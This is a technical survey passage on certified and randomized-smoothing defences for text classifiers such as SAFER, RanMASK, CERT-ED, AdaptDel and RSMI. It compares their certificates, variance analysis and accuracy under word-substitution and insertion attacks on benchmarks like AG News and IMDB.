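A defender can combine the predictions for the masked copies by counting the labels, as in the definition of the smoothed classifier, or by averaging the scores that the base classifier gives each label. With averaging, a copy labelled Sports with a score of 0.99 counts for more than one with a score of 0.51. Zeng and colleagues averaged logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into scores between 0 and 1. RanMASK's certificate applies to counting labels.

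The choice makes little difference to clean accuracy but can completely change the result of an attack test. The table shows accuracy under attack on AG News, with BERT as the base classifier. DeepWordBug is an attack program that misspells important words.

| Defence | TextFooler, votes | TextFooler, averaged scores | DeepWordBug, votes | DeepWordBug, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 78.6% | 26.1% | 78.4% | 31.9% |
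| RanMASK, 5% masking | 68.6% | 13.2% | 77.1% | 23.4% |
| RanMASK, 90% masking | 51.9% | 47.3% | 51.8% | 39.6% |

Undefended BERT kept 5.6% accuracy under TextFooler and 16.6% under DeepWordBug. SAFER looks much stronger than RanMASK at 90% masking with votes, but weaker with averaged scores. SAFER had an advantage in the TextFooler test because it used the same synonym table as the attack.

The explanation is in the importance scores that guide these programs. Suppose all 100 copies of a news item are labelled Sports, with an average score of 0.97. The attacker removes "football", and the average score falls to 0.90, but every copy is still labelled Sports. A service that returns the average score reveals that "football" matters, whereas one that returns the share of votes gives 1.00 both times, so the word's importance score is 0. If this happens for most words, the attacker has no useful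 ranking of them and cannot tell which replacements bring the text closer to a wrong label.

This happens most often when the copies are nearly identical. Zeng and colleagues measured the entropy of the outputs at the start of the TextFooler attack, which is 0 when the whole distribution falls on one label and grows as it spreads across labels. The average was 0.006 for SAFER and 0.025 for RanMASK at 5% masking, but 0.587 at 90% masking, where the outputs give the attacker much more information.

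The effect also distorts the choice of masking rate. With averaged scores, accuracy under attack generally rises with the rate and is highest at 90%. With votes, it starts high at 5%, drops steeply by 30% and then climbs again. Someone who tested only the voting version might choose 5%. At that rate, no text can be certified, and TextFooler succeeds against most texts when it has access to averaged scores.

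Part of the robustness measured with voting is therefore an artefact of the test, because the attack program relies on a signal that voting removes. An attacker could change several words at a time or use a program that needs only the final label. Zeng and colleagues expect SAFER's accuracy to drop significantly against attacks that change more than one word at once. They still recommend voting for systems in use, where it obstructs the common attack programs, but advise researchers to average scores when comparing defences.

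Averaging scores sometimes gives higher accuracy than voting. On IMDB, with RoBERTa and 30% masking, accuracy under TextFooler was 18.0% with voting and 23.5% with averaged scores, and the gap was similar under BERT-Attack.

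## What perturbed training and averaging each do to the variance of the output

SAFER and RanMASK both rely on perturbed training and on averaging over altered copies of the input. These steps act on different quantities, although papers on these defences often credit both with reducing the variance of the output. A defender who only rents a model can use only the averaging, because they cannot retrain the model.

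### Three sources of variation

One news item has the true label Sports. Each time the classifier labels an altered copy of it, the result is 1 if the label is Sports and 0 otherwise. The results can vary for three reasons.

- Copies differ. One copy may show "football" while another hides it, so the classifier may answer Sports on only some of them. A single answer has variance p(1 − p), where p is the vote share of Sports. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.16 at p = 0.8, and 0 if the classifier gives the same answer on every copy.
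- The sample is finite. The observed share of Sports among n copies varies around the true p with variance p(1 − p)/n. With 100 copies and p = 0.55, the standard deviation is about 0.05.
- Models differ. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number known as the random seed fixes these choices. Two models trained on the same data from different seeds can have different vote shares for the same text.

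Write p_s for the vote share of the model trained from seed s. If the defender picks a seed at random, trains one model and takes n votes, the variance of the observed share is

Var(p_s) + E[p_s(1 − p_s)] / n

where E is the average over seeds. Suppose that half of all seeds give a vote share of 0.9 and the other half give 0.5. The variance between models is then 0.04, and with 100 copies the sampling error adds only 0.0017. Taking more copies shrinks the 0.0017 and leaves the 0.04 as it was. To reduce the 0.04, the defender has to average several models, or find a training method that gives a high vote share from every seed.

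A model that labels every copy World has no variance between copies but is always wrong about this news item, so low variance alone is not enough. Perturbed training has to raise p, which also lowers the variance, p(1 − p), once p is above one half.

### What a vote among 100 copies can do

The table gives the chance that a majority vote returns the wrong label when there are two labels and a coin toss settles ties.

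| Vote share of the right label | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 55% | 62% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 0.55 | 45% | 38% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 2% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

When the base classifier labels a single copy correctly with probability p = 0.55, a majority vote among 100 copies is wrong about one time in six. This is much better than the 45% error rate of a single copy, but still unreliable. At p = 0.80, the same vote is wrong less than one time in a billion. At p = 0.45, voting increases the error rate from 55% for a single copy to 84% for 100 copies. As the number of copies grows, the vote converges to the label the base classifier gives most often, whether or not that label is correct.

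A certificate needs more than a bare majority of the votes. For example, with 90% masking and β = 1, RanMASK can certify a 40-word text against one changed word only if the vote share p is above 0.60. A text with p = 0.55 cannot reach that threshold however many copies the defender runs, because extra copies only bring the confidence lower bound closer to 0.55.

### How perturbed training moves the vote share

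During training, the model's loss on a text is usually −ln(s), where s is the score it gives the true label. The loss is close to 0 when s is close to 1 and grows quickly as s falls. If the model mislabels a copy, some other label has at least as high a score as the true one, so s is at most 0.5 and the loss is at least 0.69. It follows that if the average loss over all altered copies of a text is L, the model mislabels at most L/0.69 of them:

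p ≥ 1 − L/0.69

An average loss of 0.14 therefore guarantees a vote share of about 0.80. Perturbed training reduces this average directly, because it computes the loss on altered copies. Ordinary training reduces the loss only on the original wording, so it does not limit the loss when nine words in ten are missing. The guarantee covers only the training texts, and the vote share on a new text depends on how well the model generalizes.

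In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) tested the two steps separately on images. They found that training on noisy images made a network harder to attack even without averaging, but that smoothing a network that had not trained on noise was ineffective. Averaging was still necessary for a certificate.

Training can raise p only so far. Gao and colleagues proved that beyond a certain noise level, a model trained with noise may be unable to label all its training examples correctly, because noisy versions of examples with different labels start to overlap. Masked text has the same problem, which is probably why RanMASK did no better than guessing on SST-2 at 90% masking, even though its base classifier was trained on text masked at that rate.

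Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. They tested a safety filter on memes whose image and caption are each harmless but are unsafe together. When they classified random samples of the parts of each meme, the vote share for "unsafe" was too low for a certificate at every sampling rate, so they could not certify a single example. The random samples tended to break up the combination that made the meme unsafe.

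Pal and Sulam (2023) proved in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* that, without stronger assumptions about the data, a defender cannot expect any benefit from training on noise. They also described kinds of data for which the benefit does exist. Their result does not contradict the experiments, but it means that success on one dataset is weak evidence that training on noise will help on another.

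### Averaging several models

A defender can also average models trained from different seeds. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021), the defender runs k models on each noisy copy of an image, averages their raw scores, and takes the label with the highest average as that copy's vote. The k models together form a new base classifier, so the usual certificate still applies.

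Horváth and colleagues analyse the classification margin, which is the raw score of the leading label minus that of a rival. A noisy copy of an image gets the leading label if its margin over every rival is positive. They split a model's raw scores on the copy into its scores on the clean image, which vary with the seed, and the change that the noise causes. Each part contributes its own variance to the margin.

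Suppose that one part of the margin has variance v in every model and correlation ζ between any two models. The variance of an average of k such quantities is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

(kv + k(k − 1)ζv) / k² = v × (1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

If the models are unrelated, ζ is 0 and the variance falls to v/k. If they all react identically, ζ is 1 and averaging does not reduce the variance. For values in between, the variance falls towards ζv as the defender adds models.

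Horváth and colleagues estimated both correlations from 50 small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. ζ was about 0 for the clean scores and about 0.82 for the effect of the noise. The second value is high because networks trained in the same way tend to err on the same noisy copies. The table shows how much of each variance remains under the formula.

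| Models averaged | Variance due to the seed | Variance due to the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 88% |
| 5 | 20% | 86% |
| 10 | 10% | 84% |
| 50 | 2% | 82% |

Averaging models removes nearly all of the variation between seeds but less than a fifth of the variation due to noise. In the experiments, three to five models gave most of the improvement.

Like a vote among copies, averaging strengthens whichever answer the models already tend to give, so a smaller variance raises the correct label's vote share only if the average margin is positive. Suppose that the margin follows a normal distribution with mean 1, and that the seed and the noise each contribute a variance of 0.5. The chance of a positive margin, and so of a correct label, is then 84%. With ten models, the total variance falls from 1 to about 0.47, and the chance rises to 93%. If the mean were −1 instead,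 the chance would fall from 16% to 7%.

Averaging several models has a different effect from running more noisy copies through one model. Horváth and colleagues calculated the effect of each for one image, starting from a single model and 1,000 noisy copies. Using 50 times as many copies raised the expected certified radius by 28%, whereas using 50 models on the original 1,000 copies raised it by 191%. Both options need 50,000 forward passes. The extra models increase p, while the extra copies only make the estimate of p more precise. Extra models have the greatest advantage for images near the boundary between two labels. When p is already close to 1, the number of copies limits the certificate, so extra copies help more than extra models.

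Horváth and colleagues report that ensembles of 3 to 10 models increased the average certified radius by 5% to 21% over the best single model in the group. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10 with plain noisy training, where ten networks raised the average radius from 0.535 to 0.648. With a more elaborate training method, ten networks raised it only from 0.707 to 0.730, about 3%, which is below the reported range.

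In the same results, a single network had an average radius of 0.708 when its noisy training also rewarded consistent answers across noisy versions of an image. Averaging ten networks with plain noisy training gave 0.648 and took ten times as many forward passes per noisy copy.

In *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, Liu and Hoang (2023) later proposed another way to design these ensembles. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ensemble method of Horváth and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, against 41.4% for ordinary smoothing. On ImageNet the figures were 50.1% and 45.4%. All of these networks were trained with noise, so the gains from ensembling are in addition to those from perturbed training.

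### Which parts of the analysis apply to text

The formula for the variance of an average applies to text as well, provided that each pair of models has the same correlation. The rest of the analysis depends on three assumptions:

- The noise adds a change to the clean scores, and this change averages out to zero over many copies.
- The change is independent of the clean scores.
- The scores of two different models vary together in the same pattern as those of one model, only more weakly.

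Horváth and colleagues checked these assumptions with 50 networks, 100 images and 1,000 noisy copies of each image. The fit was excellent at a noise level of 0.25. At a level of 1.0, the average change was often not close to zero, because the network's response to such large noise is no longer roughly linear.

Masking most of a text is more like the second case. Hiding "football" nearly always lowers the Sports score, rather than raising it in some copies and lowering it equally in others. The analysis can allow for this by using the model's average score over all altered copies instead of its score on the original text. Horváth and colleagues also tried this version, and it fitted well at both noise levels. The change from copy to copy then averages zero by definition, but the average score may already favour the wrong label, and perturbed training corrects that.

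These numbers may not apply to text classifiers. The correlation of about 0 between seeds comes from image networks that started from independent random weights. Most BERT classifiers start from the same pretrained weights, so their errors may be more correlated, and averaging their outputs may remove less variance.

### Ordinary BERT without either step

For text, Hoang and colleagues measured how much random changes disturb a model's output by plotting the difference in loss with and without randomness for each AG News test item. They compared SAFER, RanMASK and their own defence, AdvFooler, which adds random numbers inside the network. If randomness lowers the true label's score from 0.95 to 0.10, the loss rises from 0.05 to 2.30, a difference of 2.25. The differences were spread much more widely for SAFER and RanMASK than for AdvFooler.

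The plot supports the claim that swapping or hiding words disturbs BERT more than a little internal noise does. However, Hoang and colleagues chose AdvFooler's noise level to keep the loss of clean accuracy to at most one percentage point, so a narrow spread was to be expected. The plot also mixes differences between news items with differences between copies of the same item, so it does not give p(1 − p) for any one text.

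They then attacked an ordinary BERT that applied SAFER's or RanMASK's randomness to each query, without perturbed training or averaging. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy under TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack.

| Defence | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2–46.5% | 8.9–11.9% |
| SAFER's swaps, neither step | 37.5–43.8% | 18.5–28.2% |
| SAFER, both steps | 43.3–51.4% | 43.1–50.5% |
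| RanMASK's masks, neither step | 0% | 15.6–19.5% |
| RanMASK, both steps | 52.5–61.1% | 31.0–35.8% |

On AG News, RanMASK fell from the best result in the table to 0% under all three attacks. SAFER's swaps left BERT about as easy to attack as it was undefended. Hoang and colleagues conclude that the high variance of these methods makes a model more susceptible to attack, and that the methods work only when combined with averaging and training.

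The IMDB results are less clear-cut, because both kinds of randomness made BERT harder to attack than it was undefended, even without perturbed training or averaging. Random answers can mislead the attacker, but they also harm the classifier, and the net effect depends on how much. On AG News, RanMASK hid 90% of the words, leaving about four in an average item. On IMDB it probably hid far fewer, since the complete method had a clean accuracy of 92.6%, slightly above that of undefended BERT.

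This test removes perturbed training and averaging together, so it does not show which one matters more. Some of the collapse on AG News may come from the lack of averaging alone. Suppose a model labels 95% of masked copies correctly and answers each query from a single copy. Over 100 queries, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 99.4%, even if none of the attacker's edits has any effect. An attack program that stops at the first wrong label would count that answer as a success. Hoang and colleagues ruled out such accidents in another of the paper's tests, on attacks that see only the final label, by running each apparent success through the model five times.

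Two further tests on text would separate the effects of perturbed training and averaging. One would run an ordinary BERT on 100 masked copies of each input and take a vote, and the other would run a BERT with perturbed training on one copy. If the results matched those of Gao and colleagues on images, the first model would do badly and the second would keep some of its robustness.

### Why the defender needs access to training

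The clearest evidence that averaging cannot make up for a lack of training with noise comes from images. Lin and colleagues ran ordinary smoothing, with 100,000 noisy copies per image, on networks trained with and without noise. Certified accuracy at radius 0 is the share of images for which the right label has a certified majority.

| Dataset | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
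| CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 63.4% |
| ImageNet | 0.4% | 56.5% |

With 100,000 copies, the standard deviation of the observed vote share is at most 0.0016, so sampling error cannot explain the low figures in the first column. The networks gave most noisy copies a wrong label, or spread their votes so widely that no label had a majority. Five other versions of smoothing, designed to need less computation or to give larger certificates, scored between 6.8% and 13.0% on CIFAR-10 when the network had not trained on noise.

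Lin and colleagues conclude that smoothing can certify any model in theory, but in practice the model must have been trained on noise, ideally the same noise that the defender will use for certification. The same applies to masking rates. When Hoang and colleagues lowered RanMASK's rate from 90% to 30%, they retrained the model to match.

Their own method approximates the effect of the noise instead of running noisy copies, and they report 85.4% for it on CIFAR-10 without noisy training. This figure is hard to reconcile with the 8.4%. If both refer to the same network, direct sampling shows that the right label rarely wins a majority of the noisy copies' votes, so the approximation cannot reliably predict that vote.

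For text, the argument is strongest when the perturbation is heavy. BERT's pretraining hid only about 15% of the words, and ordinary training for a classification task hides none. A copy with 90% of its words missing is unlike anything the model was trained to classify, so the correct label probably gets too few votes for averaging to help. A synonym swap usually leaves a readable sentence, which an ordinary model may classify much more accurately. The AG News results fit this pattern, at 0% with RanMASK's masks and about 38% to 44% with SAFER's swaps.

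RanMASK gives useful certificates only when the defender gets a high vote share on heavily masked copies. To do that, the defender normally needs the model's weights, labelled texts and the computing power to train on them, unless the defender can repair the masked copies before classifying them.

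## Certifying against insertions, deletions and reordering (Text-CRS, CERT-ED and AdaptDel)

SAFER and RanMASK compare an attacked text with the original position by position: first word with first word, second with second. An attacker who adds or removes a word shifts every later word, and the comparison breaks down. Take these two headlines:

- season grades for every college football team
- early season grades for every football team

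An attacker can turn the first headline into the second by inserting "early" and deleting "college". The headlines differ at five of their seven positions, so a RanMASK certificate for four changed words would not cover this attack.

The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. For these headlines it is 2. It is also 2 when TextBugger splits a word, because changing "football" to "foot ball" substitutes one word and inserts another. Other attack programs rely on such edits. BAE-Insert uses BERT to propose extra words that fit the sentence, CLARE mixes insertions with replacements, and InputReduction repeatedly removes the least important word.

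### Text-CRS: a separate noise for each operation

Text-CRS, by Zhang and colleagues, uses separate noise and a separate certificate for each kind of edit. It treats a text as a fixed-length list of word vectors, padded after the last word, and records their order separately. Substituting a synonym changes a vector, reordering changes only the order, and insertion and deletion change both. To delete a word, for instance, the method replaces its vector with padding and moves the padding to the end of the list.

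The table shows the noise for each operation and the best certified accuracy with BERT over three noise levels.

| Operation | Noise in each copy | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Swaps words for synonyms, favouring the closest | 92.8% | 89.6% |
| Reordering | Shuffles words within groups | 95.6% | 92.4% |
| Insertion | Shuffles the whole text and adds Gaussian noise to the vectors | 93.6% | 90.8% |
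| Deletion | Shuffles the whole text and turns random words into padding | 94.6% | 91.4% |

Each figure comes from 500 test texts. Certification used 100,000 copies of each text and a confidence level of 99.9%. SAFER reached 92.0% and 86.4% against substitution in the same tests.

For each operation, the defender trains a base classifier on word vectors altered by the matching noise. The layer that turns words into vectors stays frozen. This training can fail when the Gaussian noise is strong. At the highest noise level, BERT's accuracy on IMDB was 50%, no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues raised it to 84% by starting from a model already trained with weak noise. Because the noise is applied to the vectors, the defender also needs access to the model's internals when running it.

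These certified accuracies count every text with a certificate, however small. For insertions, the certificate limits the distance between the vector of the new word and the vector it replaces, which is hard to relate to actual words. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a radius of 2 for BERT covers about 53% of insertions drawn from a word's five nearest neighbours, but only about 11% of those drawn from the nearest 50.

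Huang and colleagues raised a more serious objection in the *CERT-ED* paper. Suppose an attacker deletes the first word of a text that fills all n places in the list. The padding that replaces it moves n − 1 places to the end, and each of the other n − 1 words moves up by one, which makes 2(n − 1) places in total. The Text-CRS certificate allows a total movement of at most n, so it cannot cover the deletion of an arbitrary word from any such text longer than two words.

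This objection applies to the formula more than to the noise. For insertions and deletions, the defender shuffles the whole text, which makes every word order equally likely. The vote then cannot depend on the order the attacker left the words in, so a better formula would not need to limit movement. That could rescue the certificate for deletions but not the one for insertions, because the radius for the vectors is smaller than the largest distance between two words, and an attacker can choose a word outside it.

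Padding works better when the attacker can only add words at the end. Delattre and colleagues pad every prompt to a fixed length, so an appended word replaces a padding marker. Their certificate depends on the number of appended words, not on the length of the prompt.

### CERT-ED: deleting words at random

CERT-ED uses one kind of noise for all three edits. To make each copy, the defender deletes each word independently with probability p_del and keeps the rest in order. The defender then takes a vote over the copies' predicted labels, as in RanMASK. The mechanism comes from *RS-Del* (2023), an earlier method that the same group had applied only to two-label malware detection. CERT-ED extends the certificate to any number of labels.

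Deletion is enough because two texts that differ by a few words can become identical after words are deleted. Suppose p_del is 0.9 and the correct label has a vote share of 0.80 on the original text. The lowest share it could have after one edit is:

- **Insertion: 0.72.** The defender deletes the new word from 90% of the copies, and what remains is an ordinary copy of the original. Even if all the other copies vote wrongly, the share is 0.9 × 0.80.
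- **Deletion: 0.78.** The original is now the attacked text plus one word, so the same argument runs in reverse. If q is the share on the attacked text, 0.80 can be at most 0.9q + 0.1.
- **Substitution: 0.70.** The copies match whenever the defender deletes the changed word. In the remaining 10%, the attacker might turn a right vote into a wrong one every time.

With several edits, the proof uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. When the defender happens to delete every word outside this series, the two texts produce the same copies. Substitutions do the most damage, so the certificate assumes that all r edits are substitutions. An attack can then change at most 1 − p_del^r of the votes. As with SAFER, the lead of the top label must be more than twice this amount, which gives the certified radius

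r = ⌊log_{p_del}(1 − (p₁ − p₂)/2)⌋

Here p₁ is the lower confidence bound on the top label's vote share, p₂ is the upper bound on the runner-up's, and the brackets mean rounding down. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses the same bounds to build a certificate that needs less computation.

At a deletion rate of 90%, vote shares of 0.95 and 0.05 give 5.67, so the label is safe against any five edits. Under the underlying bounds, the same text would keep its label after six insertions or 21 deletions if the attacker could make only one kind of edit. As with RanMASK, even a unanimous vote certifies at most six edits at this rate. The limit rises to 13 edits at a deletion rate of 95%.

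### Results against RanMASK

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on training texts with words deleted at the same rate as in the test. They drew 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to compute the certificate at 95% confidence, and trained RanMASK in the same way for comparison. They used AG News, IMDB, the email collection on which they had tested RanMASK, and two news collections, one for detecting unreliable articles and one for detecting satire. The table gives clean accuracy and the median number of certified edits at a deletion rate of 90%.

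| Dataset | Average words | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 92.4%, 4 edits | 91.7%, 3 edits |
| Emails | 228 | 97.7%, 6 edits | 97.8%, 6 edits |
| IMDB | 231 | 86.9%, 2 edits | 88.3%, 2 edits |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 97.9%, 6 edits | 98.3%, 6 edits |
| Satire | 385 | 92.1%, 4 edits | 93.2%, 5 edits |

For the same number of edits, CERT-ED's certificate is stronger than RanMASK's because it covers insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. CERT-ED does worse than RanMASK only on AG News. RanMASK's blank markers preserve the length of the text and the positions of the visible words. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is more useful when few words remain. In long texts, hundreds of markers may confuse the model.

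In the attack tests, CERT-ED was more accurate than RanMASK under every attack that substitutes or misspells words. On AG News, for example, its accuracy under TextFooler was 56.1%, compared with 48.5% for RanMASK and 22.1% for undefended RoBERTa. But under CLARE, which inserts words, RanMASK was more accurate, at 77.3% compared with 67.9% for CERT-ED, even though only CERT-ED has a certificate against insertions.

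Speed probably explains this. Huang and colleagues stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure. CERT-ED's copies are shorter and run faster, so CLARE made an average of 8,891 queries per text against it and 4,253 against RanMASK. The same group later repeated the test on 200 IMDB reviews, with a limit of 3,000 queries and two hours. Under CLARE, CERT-ED kept 67.5% accuracy and RanMASK kept 68.0%, compared with 82.3% and 85.5% on IMDB in the ten-minute test. The shorter time limit had probably inflated both accuracies.

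Certificates for edit distance can be computed without sampling. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained convolutional classifiers whose outputs can change only by a limited amount with each edit, so a single forward pass gives the certificate. They certified 38.80% of AG News texts at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2. The method works only for convolutional networks, and its guarantees are much smaller than those from smoothing.

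### AdaptDel: a deletion rate that depends on length

A fixed deletion rate removes the same share of words, on average, from short and long texts. At 90%, a 20-word text keeps two words on average, which may be too few to classify. A 400-word text keeps 40, which may be more than classification requires, yet its certificate still cannot exceed six edits. Raising the rate for every text helps only the long ones. When Huang and colleagues set the rate to 99%, the median certificate on the emails rose to 25 edits, with a clean accuracy of 84.2%. On AG News, accuracy fell to 25%, no better than guessing among four topics. About two thirds of the copies of an average news item would have contained no words.

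AdaptDel, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, sets the rate according to the number of words h in the text:

ψ(h) = max(p_min, 1 − k/h)

Here k is the average number of words the defender wants to keep, and p_min is the lowest deletion rate allowed. With p_min at 90%, k is 23 on IMDB. A 230-word review then has a rate of 90%, a 460-word review 95% and a 920-word review 97.5%. Reviews shorter than 230 words stay at 90%, because a lower rate would shrink their certificates, and a rate below 50% would give them no certificate.

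The CERT-ED formula no longer applies, because an attacker who inserts a word also changes the deletion rate. If a 230-word review grows to 231 words, the rate rises from 90% to 90.04%, and copies that keep many words become slightly less likely. Even when the defender deletes the inserted word, a copy with 30 of the original words is about 3% less likely than before, and one with 10 words is about 6% more likely. The attacker benefits if the votes for the right label come mainly from copies that have become less likely.

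To bound this effect, the certificate assumes the worst base classifier that fits the observed vote. It groups the copies by the number of words they keep and calculates how much the edit raises or lowers each group's probability. It then assigns the right label's votes to the groups in order, starting with the one that loses the most probability, until it has assigned the whole vote share. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one fills a quota from items of different weight and value. A matching calculation gives the most that the runner-up label could gain.

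The result depends only on the lengths of the two texts and the number of words they share in order. A program can therefore check every combination of r edits (insertions, deletions and substitutions) without listing the attacked texts or running further forward passes, and increase r until some combination lets the runner-up class tie with the top class.

AdaptDel trains its base classifier on texts shortened at these length-dependent rates. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep for each group. This search comes after training and the base classifier is not retrained, so it has to work at many deletion rates. Huang and colleagues therefore trained it on texts with random deletion rates between 70% and 99%.

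The table gives the average number of certified edits, with clean accuracy in brackets. The Yelp dataset here has five possible ratings, which makes the task harder.

| Dataset | CERT-ED, 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.75 (58.6%) | 0.99 (57.0%) | 0.77 (56.2%) |
| IMDB | 2.35 (88.3%) | 2.86 (88.0%) | 2.77 (88.1%) |
| Emails | 5.03 (97.8%) | 6.25 (97.7%) | 12.35 (96.9%) |
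| Unreliable news | 4.94 (98.2%) | 5.65 (97.9%) | 10.69 (95.1%) |

AdaptDel uses the same deletion rate as CERT-ED for a text of average length, so comparing the two isolates the benefit of adapting the rate to length. The gain is between 14% and 32%, and on Yelp and IMDB it comes mostly from the longest quarter of the texts.

The much larger gains of AdaptDel+ on the last two datasets come mostly from deleting more words, which a fixed rate can also do. Huang and colleagues report that adaptive rates enlarge the median certified set, the number of different texts that a certificate covers, by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This amounts to four or five more edits, because an attacker can choose among some 230 positions and 50,000 words, so each edit multiplies the number of texts by roughly ten million. On the emails, the median certificate covered about 10^39 texts with CERT-ED at a 90% deletion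 rate, 10^67 at 95% and 10^73 with AdaptDel+. CERT-ED's clean accuracy was 97.8% at both rates.

AdaptDel's larger certificates did not make it harder to attack in practice. On the 200 IMDB reviews, it kept 66.5% accuracy under CLARE, about the same as CERT-ED and RanMASK. Huang and colleagues point out that they chose the deletion rates to improve the worst-case bound, which does not necessarily help against the particular searches that attack programs run.

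## Training with noise inside the network (RSMI, Text-RS and DiffuseDef)

Changing the words of a text is a crude kind of noise. When Delattre and colleagues tested their filter for unsafe memes, replacing 10% of the words at random reduced its accuracy from 100% to 75.7%, and replacing half reduced it to 3.8%. With strong Gaussian noise on the image alone, accuracy was 88.6%. The two noise scales are not comparable, and the image pipeline included a denoising network, but part of the appeal of Gaussian noise is that it can be removed.

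A text classifier passes word vectors through a series of layers, 12 in the standard BERT. Each layer outputs a hidden state, with one vector for each word or piece of a word. A defender can add Gaussian noise to the word vectors or hidden states without changing the text.

### A radius in vector space is not a number of words

The formula of Cohen and colleagues, R = σΦ⁻¹(p), applies to vectors as well as pixels. With σ = 0.4 and a vote share of 0.9, the radius is 0.51. If each of an attacker's swaps moves one word vector by 0.3, two swaps move the text by √2 × 0.3, or 0.42, which is inside the radius, and three move it by 0.52, which is just outside. But a single swap that moves a vector by 0.6 also takes the text outside the radius. The radius alone therefore does not determine how many words an attacker may change.

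A word-level certificate also needs the farthest distance that any allowed edit can move the text's vector. Zhao and colleagues compute this distance, R̂, in their own defence, CISS (2022), where the allowed edits are substitutions from a synonym table. A shallow encoder turns the text into a vector, and interval bound propagation gives R̂. CISS then adds Gaussian noise to the vector and certifies the text if R̂ is no larger than R. Training penalizes the model when R̂ comes too close to R. Because only the shallow encoder needs interval bounds, the rest of the network can be deep.

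CISS reached a certified accuracy of 76.5% on IMDB, about seven points above SAFER with the same synonym table. Its radius R applies only in its internal space, as Zhang and colleagues objected in the Text-CRS paper, but comparing R with R̂ gives a guarantee about words if the attacker keeps to the table. This guarantee therefore requires the synonym table that RanMASK had made unnecessary.

### RSMI: noise layers and masks chosen by gradient

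RSMI, introduced in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023), adds noise to the hidden states and masks a small number of words. It chooses these words by their gradients, which measure how quickly the model's loss would change if a word's vector moved. The prediction depends heavily on words with large gradients, so an attacker is likely to have targeted them.

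Each training step works as follows:

1. The model reads the text while three or four of its layers add fresh Gaussian noise to their outputs, with a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. A backward pass computes the gradient for every word. The model masks the two to four words with the largest gradients.
3. The same gradients, added to the word vectors, push the text in a direction that raises the loss.
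4. The model updates its weights on the masked and perturbed text.

At test time the true label is unknown, so the model computes gradients for its predicted label. It masks the words with the largest gradients and labels the result five times, with fresh noise each time. If the majority is clear enough (the printed threshold seems to require all five to agree), RSMI returns the majority label. Otherwise it makes 50 masked versions, each time choosing the words to mask at random from a longer list of words with large gradients, and takes a vote.

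At test time, only choosing the words requires gradients. The noise layers and the vote use ordinary forward passes, but the defender needs access to the network's layers to add the noise.

Moon and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts per dataset without further limits on the attacker. They averaged raw scores instead of counting votes, as Zeng and colleagues advise for such comparisons. The table gives BERT's accuracy under attack. In these tests, the BAE attack replaces words with suggestions from BERT.

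| Defence | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, PWWS | IMDB, BAE | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, PWWS | AG News, BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 0.6% | 27.3% | 16.8% | 34.0% | 81.0% |
| SAFER | 23.8% | 30.9% | 38.2% | 46.3% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Attacked texts added to training | 32.0% | 36.6% | 52.1% | 54.9% | 66.0% | 80.1% |
| RSMI, no masking at test time | 34.9% | 57.0% | 58.4% | 60.4% | 75.3% | 77.9% |
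| RSMI | 56.4% | 58.7% | 80.2% | 63.2% | 76.1% | 86.1% |

Clean accuracy was 92.2% on IMDB and 92.7% on AG News, within two points of undefended BERT. The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over earlier defences. That holds for RoBERTa on IMDB, where accuracy under TextFooler was 73.4% with RSMI and 31.8% with the best rival, but on AG News the best rival is much closer. The 73.4% is the best of three training runs, which averaged 71.0%. On QNLI, a task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler was 49.0% with RSMI, 33.8% with SAFER and 19.8% without a defence. RSMI also worked on larger models. It raised the accuracy under attack of the 770-million-parameter T5-Large on IMDB from about 28% to 63%.

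The ablations, which remove or vary one part at a time, suggest that the noise layers provide much of the protection. On AG News, masking at test time adds less than three points under TextFooler. On IMDB it adds more than 21 points under TextFooler but fewer than two under PWWS. Raising the noise level from 0.2 to 0.4 reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 35.3% to 24.2% and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point.

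With gradient-guided masking of four words and no noise, 81.3% of attacks succeeded. With random masking of four words, the rate was 65.3% for a single copy but 82.6% when the model averaged 50 copies. Moon and colleagues conclude that random masking had mostly disrupted the attack program without making the model more robust. Their own method, RSMI, also benefits from disrupting the attack. When they reran, with fresh noise and masks, the attack texts that RSMI had mislabelled, it labelled most of them correctly. Voting instead of averaging scores raised its accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB from 56.4% to 77.2%.

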